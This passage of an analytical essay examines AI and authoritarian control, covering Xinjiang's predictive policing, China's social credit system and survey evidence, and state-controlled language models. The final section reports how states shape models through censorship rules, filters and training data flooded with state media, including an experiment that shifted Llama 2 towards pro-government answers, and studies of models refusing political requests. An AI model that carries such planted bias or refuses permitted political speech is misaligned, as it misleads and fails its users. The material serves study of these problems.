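It is unclear how much AI the platform used to select people for officials to look at. James Mulvenon, an intelligence contractor who examined the leaked bulletins for ICIJ, called the platform a "cybernetic brain" that replaces human judgment. The app's code suggests something cruder. Mulvenon may be right about parts of the central system that Human Rights Watch couldn't see, but a search of linked databases would have been enough to flag people for most of the reasons on the Aksu list. The facial recognition at checkpoints was certainly AI, but it identified people rather than predicting what they would do.

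People, rather than automated systems, did most of the policing. The Intercept's *Revealed* (2021) draws on a leaked police database from Urumqi. The database records more than two million checkpoint stops over two years in a city of 3.5 million. The neighbourhood of Qidaowan had 40 street-corner police stations for about 30,000 residents. In a single week in 2018, officers there searched 2,057 phones, scanned 935 faces, submitted 237 intelligence reports and noted that they had found no suspects. By comparison, one precinct in the city received 40 automated orders from the platform in all of 2018.

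In one of these orders, the platform alerted police to a group on the messaging app WeChat that offered free travel and included relatives of detainees. Officers rounded up one Uyghur man, who had no criminal record and had never heard of the group. They wrote that he "has good behavior" and that they did not suspect him, but they took his phone and had a local official watch his household, apparently because of his sister's religious activities five months earlier.

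Informants supplied much of the intelligence. Police paid residents for tips, then complained in a public notice that many were "filler", such as reports of children urinating in a lift. Abduweli Ayup, a Uyghur linguist who later fled, told The Intercept that groups of ten families had to report somebody every week, and that people made things up when they had nothing to report. From 2014, the authorities also sent 200,000 officials from government offices and state firms to visit residents at home and monitor them.

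Arrest targets set by higher officials probably explain more of the scale of the arrests than the software does. An official who worked with the platform told Human Rights Watch that his colleagues at first arrested people who had spread terrorist videos or taken part in riots. Later each locality had a quota, and they began arresting people at random, including drunks and neighbours who argued, and calling them extremists. This is one anonymous account, but it fits Chen's order to "round up everyone who should be rounded up".

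The same official said the checks became perfunctory because the platform sent out more tasks than anyone could do properly. When it lost track of a villager, officials would ask him whether he had been working in the fields, and record that everything was fine once he said yes. This is relevant to the condition of obedient enforcement. The app scored officials on their performance and the campaign detained those it considered disloyal, which kept officials at their posts but didn't make them do the work well. Xinjiang suggests that linked databases can direct a very large force towards many more people than its officers would have found by themselves. It offers little support for the idea that AI lets a handful of people control millions.

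### The government's account

The Chinese government called the documents that ICIJ published "pure fabrication and fake news". In a statement from its London embassy, it denied that there were any detention camps. It said that trainees at vocational centres set up to prevent terrorism learned Mandarin, job skills and the law, could go home regularly and enjoyed full personal freedom. The embassy also said that Xinjiang had thousands of terrorist incidents between the 1990s and 2016, and none in the three years since the measures began. Officials have said that their systems target terrorists "with precision".

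The attacks of 2009 and 2013–14 were real, and violence may have fallen afterwards, but outsiders can't check because the government controls information about violence in the region. Even if attacks stopped, mass detention and a dense network of police stations could explain it without prediction. The claim of precision is harder to defend. In March 2019 the government said it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014. According to the police's own figures, officials had sent more people than that to camps in one week of June 2017.

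Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) reports that some camps appear to have closed since then, but that hundreds of thousands of Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims remain in prison and mass surveillance continues. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that abuses in the region may amount to crimes against humanity. Beijing rejected that finding, and its leaders still describe "social stability" as a priority when they visit. *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) describes a more recent study by the Center for Advanced Defense Studies, a US research group, which used more than 300,000 procurement records to examine police technology in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. The study also names the companies that supplied the equipment, according to *The Paper Trail of Repression* (Introvigne, 2026). Procurement records are good evidence of what the police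 bought, but much weaker evidence of how they used it.

### Prediction errors

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that a system for predicting dissent will always fail a regime in one of two ways, depending on the threshold above which it counts a person as a risk. A low threshold produces many false positives, harmless people whom the system flags as threats. The police waste time on these people, their families and neighbours become resentful, and everyone learns that obedience doesn't guarantee safety. A high threshold produces more false negatives, real opponents whom the system misses. The rulers then see few alerts and conclude that the country is calm while opposition grows undetected. Better software can reduce total errors, but officials still have to choose between the two kinds.

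Even an accurate test would mostly flag the wrong people, because organisers of opposition are rare. Suppose that 1,300 of the 13 million Turkic Muslims in Xinjiang are organisers, or one person in 10,000, and that a test flags 99 percent of organisers and clears 99 percent of everyone else. It would flag 1,287 organisers and about 130,000 other people (1 percent of the remaining 12,998,700), so only about 1 flag in 100 would be correct.

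Raising the threshold improves that ratio, but the test then misses more organisers. The right-hand column below is for a hypothetical stricter test that wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of harmless people but misses 30 percent of organisers.

| | 99% accurate in both directions | Stricter threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Organisers found | 1,287 | 910 |
| Organisers missed | 13 | 390 |
| Harmless people flagged | about 130,000 | about 13,000 |
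| Flags that are right | about 1 in 100 | about 1 in 15 |

These results depend on how many organisers there are, which nobody knows. If there were ten times as many, about one in 11 of the first test's flags would be correct. But 99 percent accuracy is a generous assumption for software that has to infer people's intentions.

A flag only starts an investigation, and a second check could correct many of the first one's mistakes. If the second check were also 99 percent accurate and its mistakes were independent of the first's, about half of the people flagged by both would be organisers, which would make the list useful to a secret police force. But Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that requiring careful checks creates a backlog, which cancels the speed that made automation attractive. In Xinjiang, the second check was far from independent. Officials had quotas to fill and detained two thirds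 of a list of more than 24,000 people within a week. When they grew tired, they cleared people without checking them.

A police search of phones in Urumqi is a rough real-world counterpart to the example. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2023) examined the results of a mandatory app that compared the files on residents' phones with a police list of about 50,000 "violent and terrorist" items. Over nine months in 2017 and 2018, the app searched 1.2 million phones and found matches on about 1,400. Only 4 percent of those phones, or roughly 56, held files that called for violence. The true number may be higher, because nearly half of the 1,400 phones held matching files that Human Rights Watch could not identify. But 57 percent of the roughly 1,000 different files the app found were common religious material, such as readings from the Quran.

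The app rarely misidentified files, because it matched each one by a unique digital signature. But it wrongly treated a recording of the Quran as a sign of terrorism, and more accurate matching would only have repeated that mistake more reliably. Better AI can help a regime recognise whatever officials have decided is suspicious, but better recognition doesn't correct their misjudgements about what is suspicious.

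People also change their behaviour once they know what the police are looking for. Some Urumqi residents switched to older phones to avoid the inspections. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect such adaptation to make any model outdated, but a state that watches people this closely can also treat the adaptation as a signal. The app flagged phones that went off the network, and in the Aksu list, officials gave "switching off their phone repeatedly" as grounds for detention. Catching evasion this way produces still more false positives, because phones also go offline for innocent reasons, such as a dead battery.

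The evidence from Xinjiang supports Anastasopoulos and Lian's prediction about grievances better than their prediction about false confidence. Police reports from 2017 record complaints from residents whose phones officers had checked more than three times, so false positives did create grievances, and the police knew it. False confidence is harder to establish. When officers in Qidaowan reported finding no suspects in a week of searches, their superiors could not tell from the report whether there were none to find or the searches had missed them. No large uprising has since taken the authorities in Xinjiang by surprise, so there is no clear case of the police missing a serious threat. Anastasopoulos and Lian take their own examples from outside Xinjiang, mainly China's health codes, facial recognition in Moscow and the cameras that Iran uses to enforce its dress code.

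### A regime that doesn't mind being wrong

The argument from errors depends on mistakes harming the regime. Most of the harm falls on the people detained, who in Xinjiang had no vote, no independent court and no free press. A government that cared only about stopping the 1,300 organisers might accept 130,000 wrongful detentions. The Chinese government detained about a million people, nearly eight times as many as the imaginary test would flag by mistake. Errors in the software can't explain a number that large, and fear of errors evidently didn't prevent the detentions.

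These detentions may not have been errors. Human Rights Watch concluded in 2019 that finding real terrorists was not a central goal of the platform. If the aim was to weaken Uyghur religion and identity, a man who taught his children the Quran was the kind of person officials wanted to find. The base-rate calculation measures how well a system finds organisers, so it is little help in assessing a campaign against a whole way of life.

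Errors can also be useful to a regime. Samantha Hoffman, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, told ICIJ that part of the fear comes from the fact that "you don't know when you're not OK". People who have to guess at a rule tend to avoid more than it forbids. Former residents told Human Rights Watch that they didn't know which content was illegal, and many avoided saying anything of substance to their families. At one mosque in Urumqi, visits fell by more than 96 percent in a year. In their report, local police attributed the decline partly to fear, and partly to the imam's departure, a temporary closure and the number of worshippers who had left the city or gone to camps.

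Anastasopoulos and Lian call deterrence that rests on a system's reputation the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. They expect the bluff to fail once people see the system make mistakes. That seems right for a camera that a mask can fool, but it is less convincing for Xinjiang, where a mistake could put someone in a camp for a year. Seeing a harmless neighbour disappear shows people that the system makes mistakes, but it doesn't make them fear it less. Their account of Iran supports the same conclusion. Cameras did not stop millions of people from protesting in January 2026, and the regime survived by killing protesters, perhaps more than 30,000 of them.

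A government can more easily maintain this indifference when the people it harms are a small minority. Turkic Muslims in Xinjiang are about 1 percent of China's population, and the rest of the country kept working and paying taxes while officials filled the camps. Detaining people at the same rate nationwide would mean locking up more than 100 million. The pandemic lockdowns, by contrast, affected everybody, and the government abandoned them soon after the protests of 2022. Xinjiang therefore shows that a strong state can use very inaccurate prediction to crush a group it is willing to harm, but it is much weaker evidence that the same method would control a whole country.

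The government wants to extend predictive policing beyond Xinjiang. By January 2020, CETC had contracted to build a similar platform in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, where many Hui Muslims live. In 2024 the minister of public security ordered police across the country to move towards "predictive policing", according to The Insider's *FT*, a summary of a Financial Times investigation from May 2026. The 12 tenders that the newspaper studied had budgets of about 1 million to 10 million yuan per district, which pay for new functions on existing networks. Antena 3's *Algoritmul care te vede înainte să te miști*, another summary, describes cameras that raise an alert when a crowd gathers or someone lingers near a bridge, and that find footage from a typed request such as "a woman in a red hat". It also quotes the political scientist Minxin Pei, who thinks the older network was poor at helping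 police predict the intentions of people they weren't already watching. The new cameras should save officers many hours of searching through video. But most of the alerts respond to what people are already doing on camera, so an organiser who has not yet done anything in public would not trigger them.

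## China's social credit system and public consent to control

Most Chinese people who have answered surveys about the social credit system say they approve of it, whereas officials in Xinjiang did not ask for the consent of the people they watched. The system is a collection of government databases, blacklists and ratings that record whether people, companies and public bodies obey the law and pay what they owe. If people willingly accept this in return for order, the loss of pluralism and dignity in the convergence scenario might be a trade-off they have chosen.

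### There is no national score

In building China's social credit system, officials have concentrated on files that show whether people and companies comply with the law. The State Council, China's cabinet, published its plan for the system in 2014, and *China's Social Credit System in 2021* (Drinhausen and Brussee, 2021) reports that an all-encompassing score was never part of it. Many people outside China nevertheless believe that the government gives every citizen a single score that rises and falls with everything they do. Brussee's *China's social credit score* calls this "more bogeyman than reality". Chinese state media can add to the confusion. When American users of a Chinese app asked whether China tracks citizens and assigns them a score, Beijing Review answered "yes" and then described a system for sharing compliance data.

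The court blacklist is the part of China's social credit system that affects individuals most directly. Since 2013, courts have published the names of people who can pay a court judgment but refuse to. People on the list can't buy plane or high-speed rail tickets, and they usually get off it by paying. Regulators keep their own blacklists for serious offences in fields such as tax and food safety. Companies on these lists can lose access to government funds, tax incentives and securities offerings, according to Interesse's *China's Social Credit System Raises Stakes for Dishonest Businesses*.

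City pilots come closest to the popular picture of social credit. In Rongcheng, a small city in Shandong province, residents started with 1,000 points and gained or lost points for particular acts. By 2018, 43 city governments had pilots of some kind, according to *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System*, a research brief from Stanford University's SCCEI. Depending on the city, a bad record could keep people out of good schools, hotels or government jobs, or put their names on a billboard. At least ten local governments included penalties for protesters and for petitioners, who take complaints about local officials to higher authorities.

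Foreign reports often confused these pilots with Sesame Credit, a commercial score that an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba offers its customers. According to MERICS's summary of Drinhausen and Brussee's report, private technology companies had no part in developing the official system.

Very little of the official system uses AI. Brussee's *China's digital paradox* describes it as fragmented and "almost entirely driven by humans and low-tech digitalization". SCCEI found that most local systems were for sharing data and made limited use of advanced algorithms. That could change. UA.News' *Chinese scholar warns AI could turn social rating into surveillance* describes a state-funded article by Lin Jianxing, a doctoral student in law at Sichuan University, about ratings that use algorithms to predict what a person might do. Lin warns that without strict rules on data, such ratings could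 shift from managing risk to monitoring behaviour.

The system currently does little to detect opposition early, because most penalties follow a court judgment or an offence. It helps more with enforcement. When booking software blocks a blacklisted person from buying a ticket, the state doesn't have to rely on a police officer to obey an order to stop him.

### Rules without a law

China still has no national social credit law. The legislature put one on its agenda in 2018, and officials had a first internal draft in 2020, according to 9DASHLINE's *What's new about China's new (draft) social credit law?*. In 2022 the state planning agency and the central bank published a draft for comment. Huld's *Building China's Social Credit System* describes it as an attempt to define the main concepts and standardise how officials apply them. The legislature's agenda up to 2028, translated in NPC Observer's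 *China 14th NPC Five-Year Legislative Plan*, puts the law in the second tier, among bills to be submitted "when the conditions become ripe". The NPC Standing Committee's *2026 NPCSC Legislative Plan* lists 34 bills for debate and more than twenty others to prepare, none of which is a social credit law.

The system is therefore based mainly on Party and government documents, and the recent ones are meant to make it more uniform and less arbitrary. In December 2020 the State Council told officials to keep records, blacklists and penalties strictly within the law and to define their scope accurately, according to China Justice Observer. In March 2025 the State Council and the Party leadership issued a guideline with 23 measures, which calls for one set of rules for all types of entities. Table.Media's *Social Credit System* (2025) notes that the guideline still doesn't create a universal score.

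A plan from spring 2026 sets up four-level ratings for companies, updated at least once a year. In Backer's (2026) translation, officials must publish the rules and may not use the ratings to reduce the public services that a business is legally entitled to. Since 1 April 2026, companies have also had new procedures for "credit repair", the removal of negative records (CMS, *Corporate Reputation in China*, 2025). These are improvements, at least on paper, but the protection for public services applies to businesses, and the government that made these rules can change them without a vote in the legislature.

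### What Chinese people say about it

Genia Kostka, a political scientist at the Free University of Berlin, surveyed about 2,200 internet users across China in early 2018. Eighty percent approved of social credit systems, 19 percent were neutral and 1 percent disapproved. *China's Social Credit Systems and Public Opinion* (Kostka 2019) reports that approval was strongest among wealthier, better-educated and urban people, and higher among older people than younger ones. This surprised Kostka, since one might expect these groups to worry most about privacy.

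It's not clear what the respondents were approving of. According to MERICS's *China's social credit systems are highly popular*, 43 percent of them lived in a place with a government pilot, but only 11 percent of those knew it. So about one respondent in twenty was knowingly part of a government scheme. The survey also asked about commercial systems such as Sesame Credit, which many Chinese people used and which could bring small benefits such as rentals without a deposit. Most respondents who approved of the government's system were probably approving of an idea they had heard about.

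Chuncheng Liu surveyed 1,173 urban adults and also found more support among advantaged groups, but less among Communist Party members and others with closer ties to the state. SCCEI's *Who Supports Social Credit Systems in China?* suggests that people with these ties may resent the extra scrutiny but lack the power to avoid it.

In 2019 Xu Xu, Kostka and Xun Cao tested whether approval of the social credit system depends on what people know about it. They randomly divided 750 students at three elite universities into four groups. One group read about the system keeping order, for example by punishing a drunk driver who had caused an accident. Another read about political repression, such as punishing a citizen who had criticised the government. A third read about both and the fourth about neither. Support averaged 7.5 out of 10. SCCEI reports that learning about repression lowered it by 12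 percent, or about 0.9 points. Reading about order did not raise support.

The fall was larger among students who got their information only from state media. Xu, Kostka and Cao also examined 646 state media reports on social credit and found that 2.8 percent were negative. Only one contained a sentence about possible political repression. In a separate survey of 2,028 internet users, people who had learned about the system from state media supported it more. These results suggest that censorship and propaganda produce part of the approval but not all of it, because students who had just read about a punished critic still gave the system around 6.6 out of 10.

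### Reading answers given under censorship

People who fear punishment may not tell a stranger what they think of the government. To check for this, Kostka held in-depth interviews with users of social credit systems, who expressed similar views. According to an article on the political science website Good Authority, this gave the researchers confidence in the survey answers. It's a weak check, since someone who is wary of an anonymous online form has more reason to be wary of an interviewer. The MERICS article also cites the strong approval of half the respondents as reassurance, but a frightened person might well choose the strongest available answer. Some critics may have chosen the neutral option, which would make the 19 percent who were neutral more interesting than the 1 percent who disapproved.

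A randomised experiment solves part of this problem. If every student exaggerated their support by one point, the exaggeration would cancel out when the researchers compared the groups. But the students who read about a punished critic had just seen a reason to be careful, so they may have exaggerated more than the others. In that case, the true fall in support was larger than 12 percent. The true fall could also have been smaller, if some students guessed what the researchers hoped to find and answered to match.

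List experiments let people disagree without revealing that they do. Researchers give one group three harmless statements and ask only how many each person agrees with. A second group gets the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the Communist Party". If the first group agrees with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.6, about 60 percent of people agree with the sensitive statement, though nobody can tell which people.

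Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick used list experiments in China in a 2024 study in *The China Quarterly*. When asked directly, more than 90 percent of respondents said they supported the Party. Other surveys have found similar levels of support, and Hickel, in *Support for government in China*, cites a 2018 figure of 94.6 percent for trust in the national government. In the list experiments, support was between 50 and 70 percent, and the researchers treat even that as an upper limit.

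If people exaggerated their approval of social credit as much as their support for the Party, true approval would be roughly 40 to 60 percent instead of 80. The exaggeration is probably smaller, because a blacklist for debtors is a much less dangerous subject than the Party. The system was probably popular in 2018, although less popular than the 80 percent figure suggests.

Approval can also include resignation. FES's *Closing Regulatory Loopholes or Imposing Total Control?*, an article based on the same survey, reports that most respondents were hardly worried that the government would misuse their data for surveillance, and that most believed the intelligence services could already access that data. People who think the state can already see everything give up little by approving of another database.

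### The case for accepting the exchange

The best defence of the system is that people suffer harm without it. In 2008 Chinese dairy companies sold milk powder containing melamine, an industrial chemical, which killed six babies and made about 300,000 ill. About three quarters of Kostka's respondents thought that Chinese society had a trust problem. In a country with weak courts, a worker whose employer withholds his wages may have no practical way to recover them. A blacklist that shuts the employer out of public contracts may do more for the worker's dignity than a right to sue that he can't afford to use. Defenders can add that private companies also issue credit ratings in Germany (Schufa) and the United States (FICO).

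AcaWiki's *China's Social Credit System*, a summary of research on the system's origins, traces it partly to the idea that a state should foster social morality as well as enforce the law. This idea has a long history in China and many people there share it, though a liberal may find it intrusive.

In *The China Model* (2015), the political theorist Daniel Bell defends political meritocracy, the selection of leaders for ability and virtue instead of by competitive election. In his ideal system, officials spend decades running counties, cities and provinces, and their superiors promote those who do it well. He argues that voters in electoral democracies can choose a leader who has never governed anything, and that they have little reason to consider foreigners or people not yet born. Bell accepts village elections but thinks elections would make the selection of national leaders worse.

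Bell's book is about choosing leaders, and applying it to social credit requires the further assumption that competent officials who want to keep their jobs will use monitoring mostly for purposes the public supports. Citizens would then get safe food and honest traders, and lose only a chance to vote for parties they don't much want. There is some evidence for this. In 2020 the city of Suzhou introduced a "civility code" that would have scored residents' behaviour, and withdrew it within days after people complained online. In Henan, superiors punished five officials after bank depositors' health codes were turned red.

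### Objections about freedom, reasons and consent

The philosopher Philip Pettit gives a reason to reject the exchange even if the government behaves well. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that people are free only if nobody can interfere with them at will. A slave with a kind master is still a slave, because the kindness depends on the master's mood. Applied to social credit, the objection is that citizens cannot themselves stop the government from adding offences to the blacklist. Suzhou's government gave way, but at least ten other local governments introduced penalties for petitioners and protesters. The Henan depositors got redress only because higher officials decided to act.

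Superiors decide on promotions, so if they want fewer petitions, a good record will mean fewer petitions. This weakens one answer Bell could give, that the promotion system restrains officials. Defenders could also point out, correctly, that majorities in democracies sometimes treat minorities badly. Pettit thinks elections are insufficient for the same reason, so he also wants courts and other institutions through which individuals can contest decisions.

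Another objection is that scores deny people reasons and an appeal. The objection is weaker against the court blacklist, because a debtor on it knows which judgment put him there and can ask the court to correct an error, which is far more than people in Xinjiang got. It is stronger against the vague local schemes, since the thousands of documents that govern social credit contain no clear definition of "credit", according to MERICS.

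It would be stronger still against the predictive ratings that Lin describes, because a person can't disprove a prediction about what he will do next year in the way that a debtor can prove he has paid. Lin also points out that a low rating may affect how hospitals, lenders and public offices treat a person without formally restricting his rights, in which case he may have no decision to appeal. Other people may penalise him too. In the survey of 2,028 internet users, 62 percent said they would look at a friend with a low score differently or hesitate to think well of him.

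The remaining objection is that approval isn't consent when people can't hear or voice the alternatives. State media hardly mentioned repression, and the students' support fell when they learned of it. Some criticism is possible, since Lin published his warning in a Chinese journal with state funding. But he was a law student asking for better rules, and no party can exist that campaigns to abolish the system. A majority also can't consent on behalf of the petitioner who was penalized for his complaint.

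### If the system were accurate and popular

Suppose every record were correct and 80 percent of people, knowing all of the system's uses, sincerely approved of it. Much of the complaint about appeals would disappear, because nobody would suffer from a mistaken entry. But accurate records establish only what people did. A woman whose file correctly shows that she petitioned in Beijing might accept the facts and still object that petitioning shouldn't count against her. She is owed reasons, in the sense that matters for dignity, only if she can challenge the rule as well as the record.

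The objection about consent would be much weaker for the 80 percent. It would still apply to everyone else, and to the 80 percent if they later changed their minds and had no way to act on it.

Pettit's objection would still hold, because it concerns who can stop the government, and neither accuracy nor popularity gives citizens that power. Someone who cares only about how well people's lives go may not be persuaded, and could reasonably prefer safe milk to a freedom that hardly anyone misses. But the objection also has a practical form that should matter to that person. A bad government can follow a competent one, and by then the parties, newspapers and associations that could have organised against it may no longer exist.

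Bell recognises that a meritocracy has trouble showing that its people accept it, and suggests that China could hold a referendum on its political system. But a vote would show consent only if opponents could campaign for a "no", publish evidence of repression and remain safe if they lost. A government that allowed this would have to restore much of the pluralism it had given up for stability.

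## State-controlled language models and what rulers can learn from them

Chinese students' support for social credit depended partly on what they could read about it. Large language models are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce and interpret language. They give a government another way to influence what people know, because many people now ask a chatbot for information they once looked up. The models may also help a government find out what people think. These two uses conflict, because a government that frightens people into silence has less honest text to learn from.

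### Where a state can intervene

A developer first trains a model to predict the next word in a vast collection of text, and the model picks up facts and opinions from it. A state can influence this text by making developers leave out certain sources or by filling the internet with its own articles. The developer then fine-tunes the model by giving it examples of good answers or rewarding the answers that human raters prefer, and can use this stage to train it to refuse a subject or repeat an official position. Separate programs called filters can also block a user's question or the model's answer. If developers need a licence to release a model, they have a strong reason to apply these controls themselves.

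China's government uses all of these methods. Its Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require models to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that harms the nation's image. A company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithms with the internet regulator before it releases a service that could influence public opinion. According to *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026), 238 services completed this registration in 2024.

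A national standard from 2025 turns the rules into numbers. Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *The party's AI*, a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describe its main requirements:

- Developers must exclude any source in which more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal or undesirable".
- They must check at least 4,000 items by hand from each body of training data, and at least 96 percent must pass.
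- The model must refuse at least 95 percent of questions that breach socialist values or incite subversion.
- It must refuse fewer than 5 percent of acceptable questions, such as neutral ones about history or culture.

The last requirement stops developers from avoiding risk by building a model that refuses anything close to politics, because the government wants products that are useful as well as obedient. As an example of what is off limits, a set of test questions that Fudan University and a standards institute published in 2024 classes "How to plan a peaceful demonstration?" as a violation of socialist values.

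The regulator also checks models after release. During a campaign from April to July 2025, it reported that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had improved their filters for politically sensitive content.

### What Chinese models refuse to answer

Pan and Xu (the same Xu Xu who tested students' support for social credit) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the subjects from events that censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. They put the full set of questions to most of the models in 100 separate conversations. These are the refusal rates for questions in Chinese:

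| Model | Tested in | Questions refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BaiChuan (China) | 2023 | 60% |
| DeepSeek (China) | 2025 | 36% |
| Ernie Bot (China) | 2023 | 32% |
| ChatGLM (China) | 2023 | 10% |
| Five American models | 2023 and 2025 | 0–3% |

Users who get a refusal at least know that they are missing something, while users who get a false answer may not. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the foreign models. But the rate for BaiChuan and ChatGLM was only about 8 percent, so false answers were a less general problem than refusals. Some of the false answers may also be unintentional, because a model trained on no text about Liu will often invent something.

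Chinese models might also refuse more questions because their developers have different training data or less money than American ones, so Pan and Xu tested these explanations. Asking in English instead of Chinese changed a model's refusal rate much less than the gap between Chinese and foreign models, so Chinese-language training text can't explain most of the difference. The gap also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, which makes weaker technology an unlikely explanation. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study released before the 2023 rules took effect, refused least, but it is a single model with academic origins. Pan and Xu don't claim to have proved that regulation caused the refusals, but the rules require refusals and the regulator audits for them, so compliance is the most likely explanation.

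### What open weights change

Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the models. This allowed Ryan and colleagues to distinguish censorship within a model from censorship by a filter around it. They collected about 200 images, most of them on twelve sensitive subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, and asked models to describe them in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese.

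On Alibaba's international service, its Qwen model responded to fewer than 30 percent of the prompts with sensitive images. On an American company's servers, it responded to 98 percent in English, 80 percent in Simplified Chinese and 65 percent in Traditional Chinese. Zhipu AI's GLM refused most of the sensitive subjects on Zhipu's service and almost nothing on American servers. GLM's refusals therefore came almost entirely from the filter on Zhipu's service, while some of Qwen's came from the model itself.

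The filter on Alibaba's service was also crude. It blocked 15 percent of a comparison set made up mainly of protests unrelated to China, such as Black Lives Matter marches. On American servers, Qwen described all of them.

But running a model without its filter doesn't make its answers neutral. Even on American servers, Qwen and GLM tended to leave out words such as "crackdown" when they described pictures of Tiananmen. When Ernie was shown a Falun Gong protest in London, its answer in English mentioned the Chinese government's persecution of the group, while its answer in Simplified Chinese warned the user to resist "the infiltration of cults". Ordinary users may see somewhat less of this, because the researchers began by telling each model its name and developer, which may have made its answers more cautious.

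Users can also retrain a published model. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. Retraining works best for refusals, which are easy to find. Facts that the developer left out of the training data are harder to restore, because somebody has to notice they are missing.

Open weights weaken Beijing's control over foreign users more than its control over its own citizens. A Chinese company that offers a retrained model to the public still needs approval, and most people use a ready-made app. Ryan and colleagues add that published weights make it cheaper for Chinese companies and universities to build censorship tools.

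### State media in foreign models

A government that publishes a lot of text can influence even models it doesn't regulate. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of training text, for passages from about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, which was 1.64 percent of the total and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that named political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer couldn't remove most of the material by blocking official websites.

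To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers further trained Llama 2 on scripted articles. Llama 2 is a small open model from Meta with little Chinese in its original training data. After 6,400 articles, almost 80 percent of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's. Other state-controlled news on the same subjects and ordinary Chinese web pages had smaller effects. After 64,000 scripted articles, the model stopped describing China as an autocracy and called it a democratic country.

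The researchers could not retrain commercial models, so they asked the models the same questions in Chinese and English. Human raters who didn't know which language each answer came from judged GPT-3.5's Chinese answers more favourable to China's government 75 percent of the time. On subjects unrelated to China, they chose the Chinese answers about half the time. A further test covered 37 countries. Where the press was less free, models gave more favourable answers in the local language than in English.

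The comparison between languages can't show how much of the difference comes from state media, because people who write in Chinese may simply think better of China. The experiment with Llama shows that state media can have this effect, but Waight and colleagues don't know how closely the experiment resembles the training of commercial models. Solomon Messing, one of the study's co-authors, repeated the comparisons on current models and found that all of them still gave more pro-government answers about China in Chinese. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages.

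The Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up to review its content decisions, found that American models also sometimes apply foreign speech restrictions. Its researchers, working from Australia, asked ten commercial models for political criticism such as protest flyers (Osmonbekov 2026, *'Multi-part case study on China's media' finds that AI models can't hallucinate*). On average, the models refused 34 percent of requests about five countries with restrictive speech laws and 14 percent about five freer ones. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping but produced all five against Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the political requests, so developers can avoid the problem.

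These findings support only a weak version of the adoption claim. There is no evidence that any government ordered the American models to behave this way, and a user who is refused an answer can try a competitor's model. Still, Chinese speakers abroad may get more of Beijing's view than they expect from an American product, which would make foreign sources of information slightly less threatening to the Party.

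### Monitoring and propaganda

The companies that run chatbots can see some attempts to use them for repression. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts, probably run from China, whose users had asked ChatGPT to help debug and advertise software for tracking social media posts about protests in Western countries. The users' material claimed that the results went to Chinese authorities. In the same report, OpenAI described accounts that had produced Spanish-language articles critical of the United States, some of which Latin American news sites published. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that a user had asked for help with a proposal to match travel bookings against police records and warn of Uyghurs' movements.

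These reports are good evidence of what people wanted to build but weaker evidence of what governments use, because OpenAI sees only what its users type and can't tell whether anyone finished the software. An official who made the same requests to a Chinese model would not appear in the reports.

Other evidence comes from procurement documents and accounts by the people targeted. Ryan and colleagues report that the Chinese government is developing models to monitor opinion in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. Companies have little commercial reason to build good models for such small languages, so the state is paying for them. If these models work, minorities will lose some of the privacy they had because few officials understood their languages. *How AI is Powering Transnational Repression* (Harrison and Wisniak, 2026) describes a fake video that state-linked accounts reportedly spread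 in 2025 to discredit Rushan Abbas, a Uyghur campaigner in the United States.

AI also does much of the routine censorship inside China. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026), by former Hong Kong legislator Nathan Law, explains that software screens posts and messages first and leaves unclear cases to human reviewers. It recounts how a WeChat user sent a colleague a joke about immortality after a microphone caught Xi and Vladimir Putin in September 2025 discussing organ transplants and living to 150. The colleague never received the joke. Large companies such as Tencent and Baidu sell their filters to smaller ones, so even a small platform can censor cheaply.

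Automation should make censorship depend less on the obedience of large numbers of staff. But Ryan and colleagues studied more than 100 job advertisements and found that companies still hire people to make cultural and political judgements that the software can't make. Law thinks it's unclear whether AI has reduced the total cost of keeping order.

### The ruler's information problem

Censorship hides people's views from the government as well as from one another. The list experiments on support for the Party suggest that many Chinese citizens hide what they think even from researchers. Local officials also hide bad news from their superiors. A ruler may therefore not learn how angry people are until they are protesting.

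Some writers who think AI favours dictators, including Harari, expect it to solve this problem. People can lie to a pollster, but it's much harder to spend months disguising where they go, what they buy and whom they call. A central computer could collect this information directly from phones and payment systems, bypassing county officials who might distort it to win promotion. A ruler could then learn that a policy was failing and correct it without allowing a free press or risking an election.

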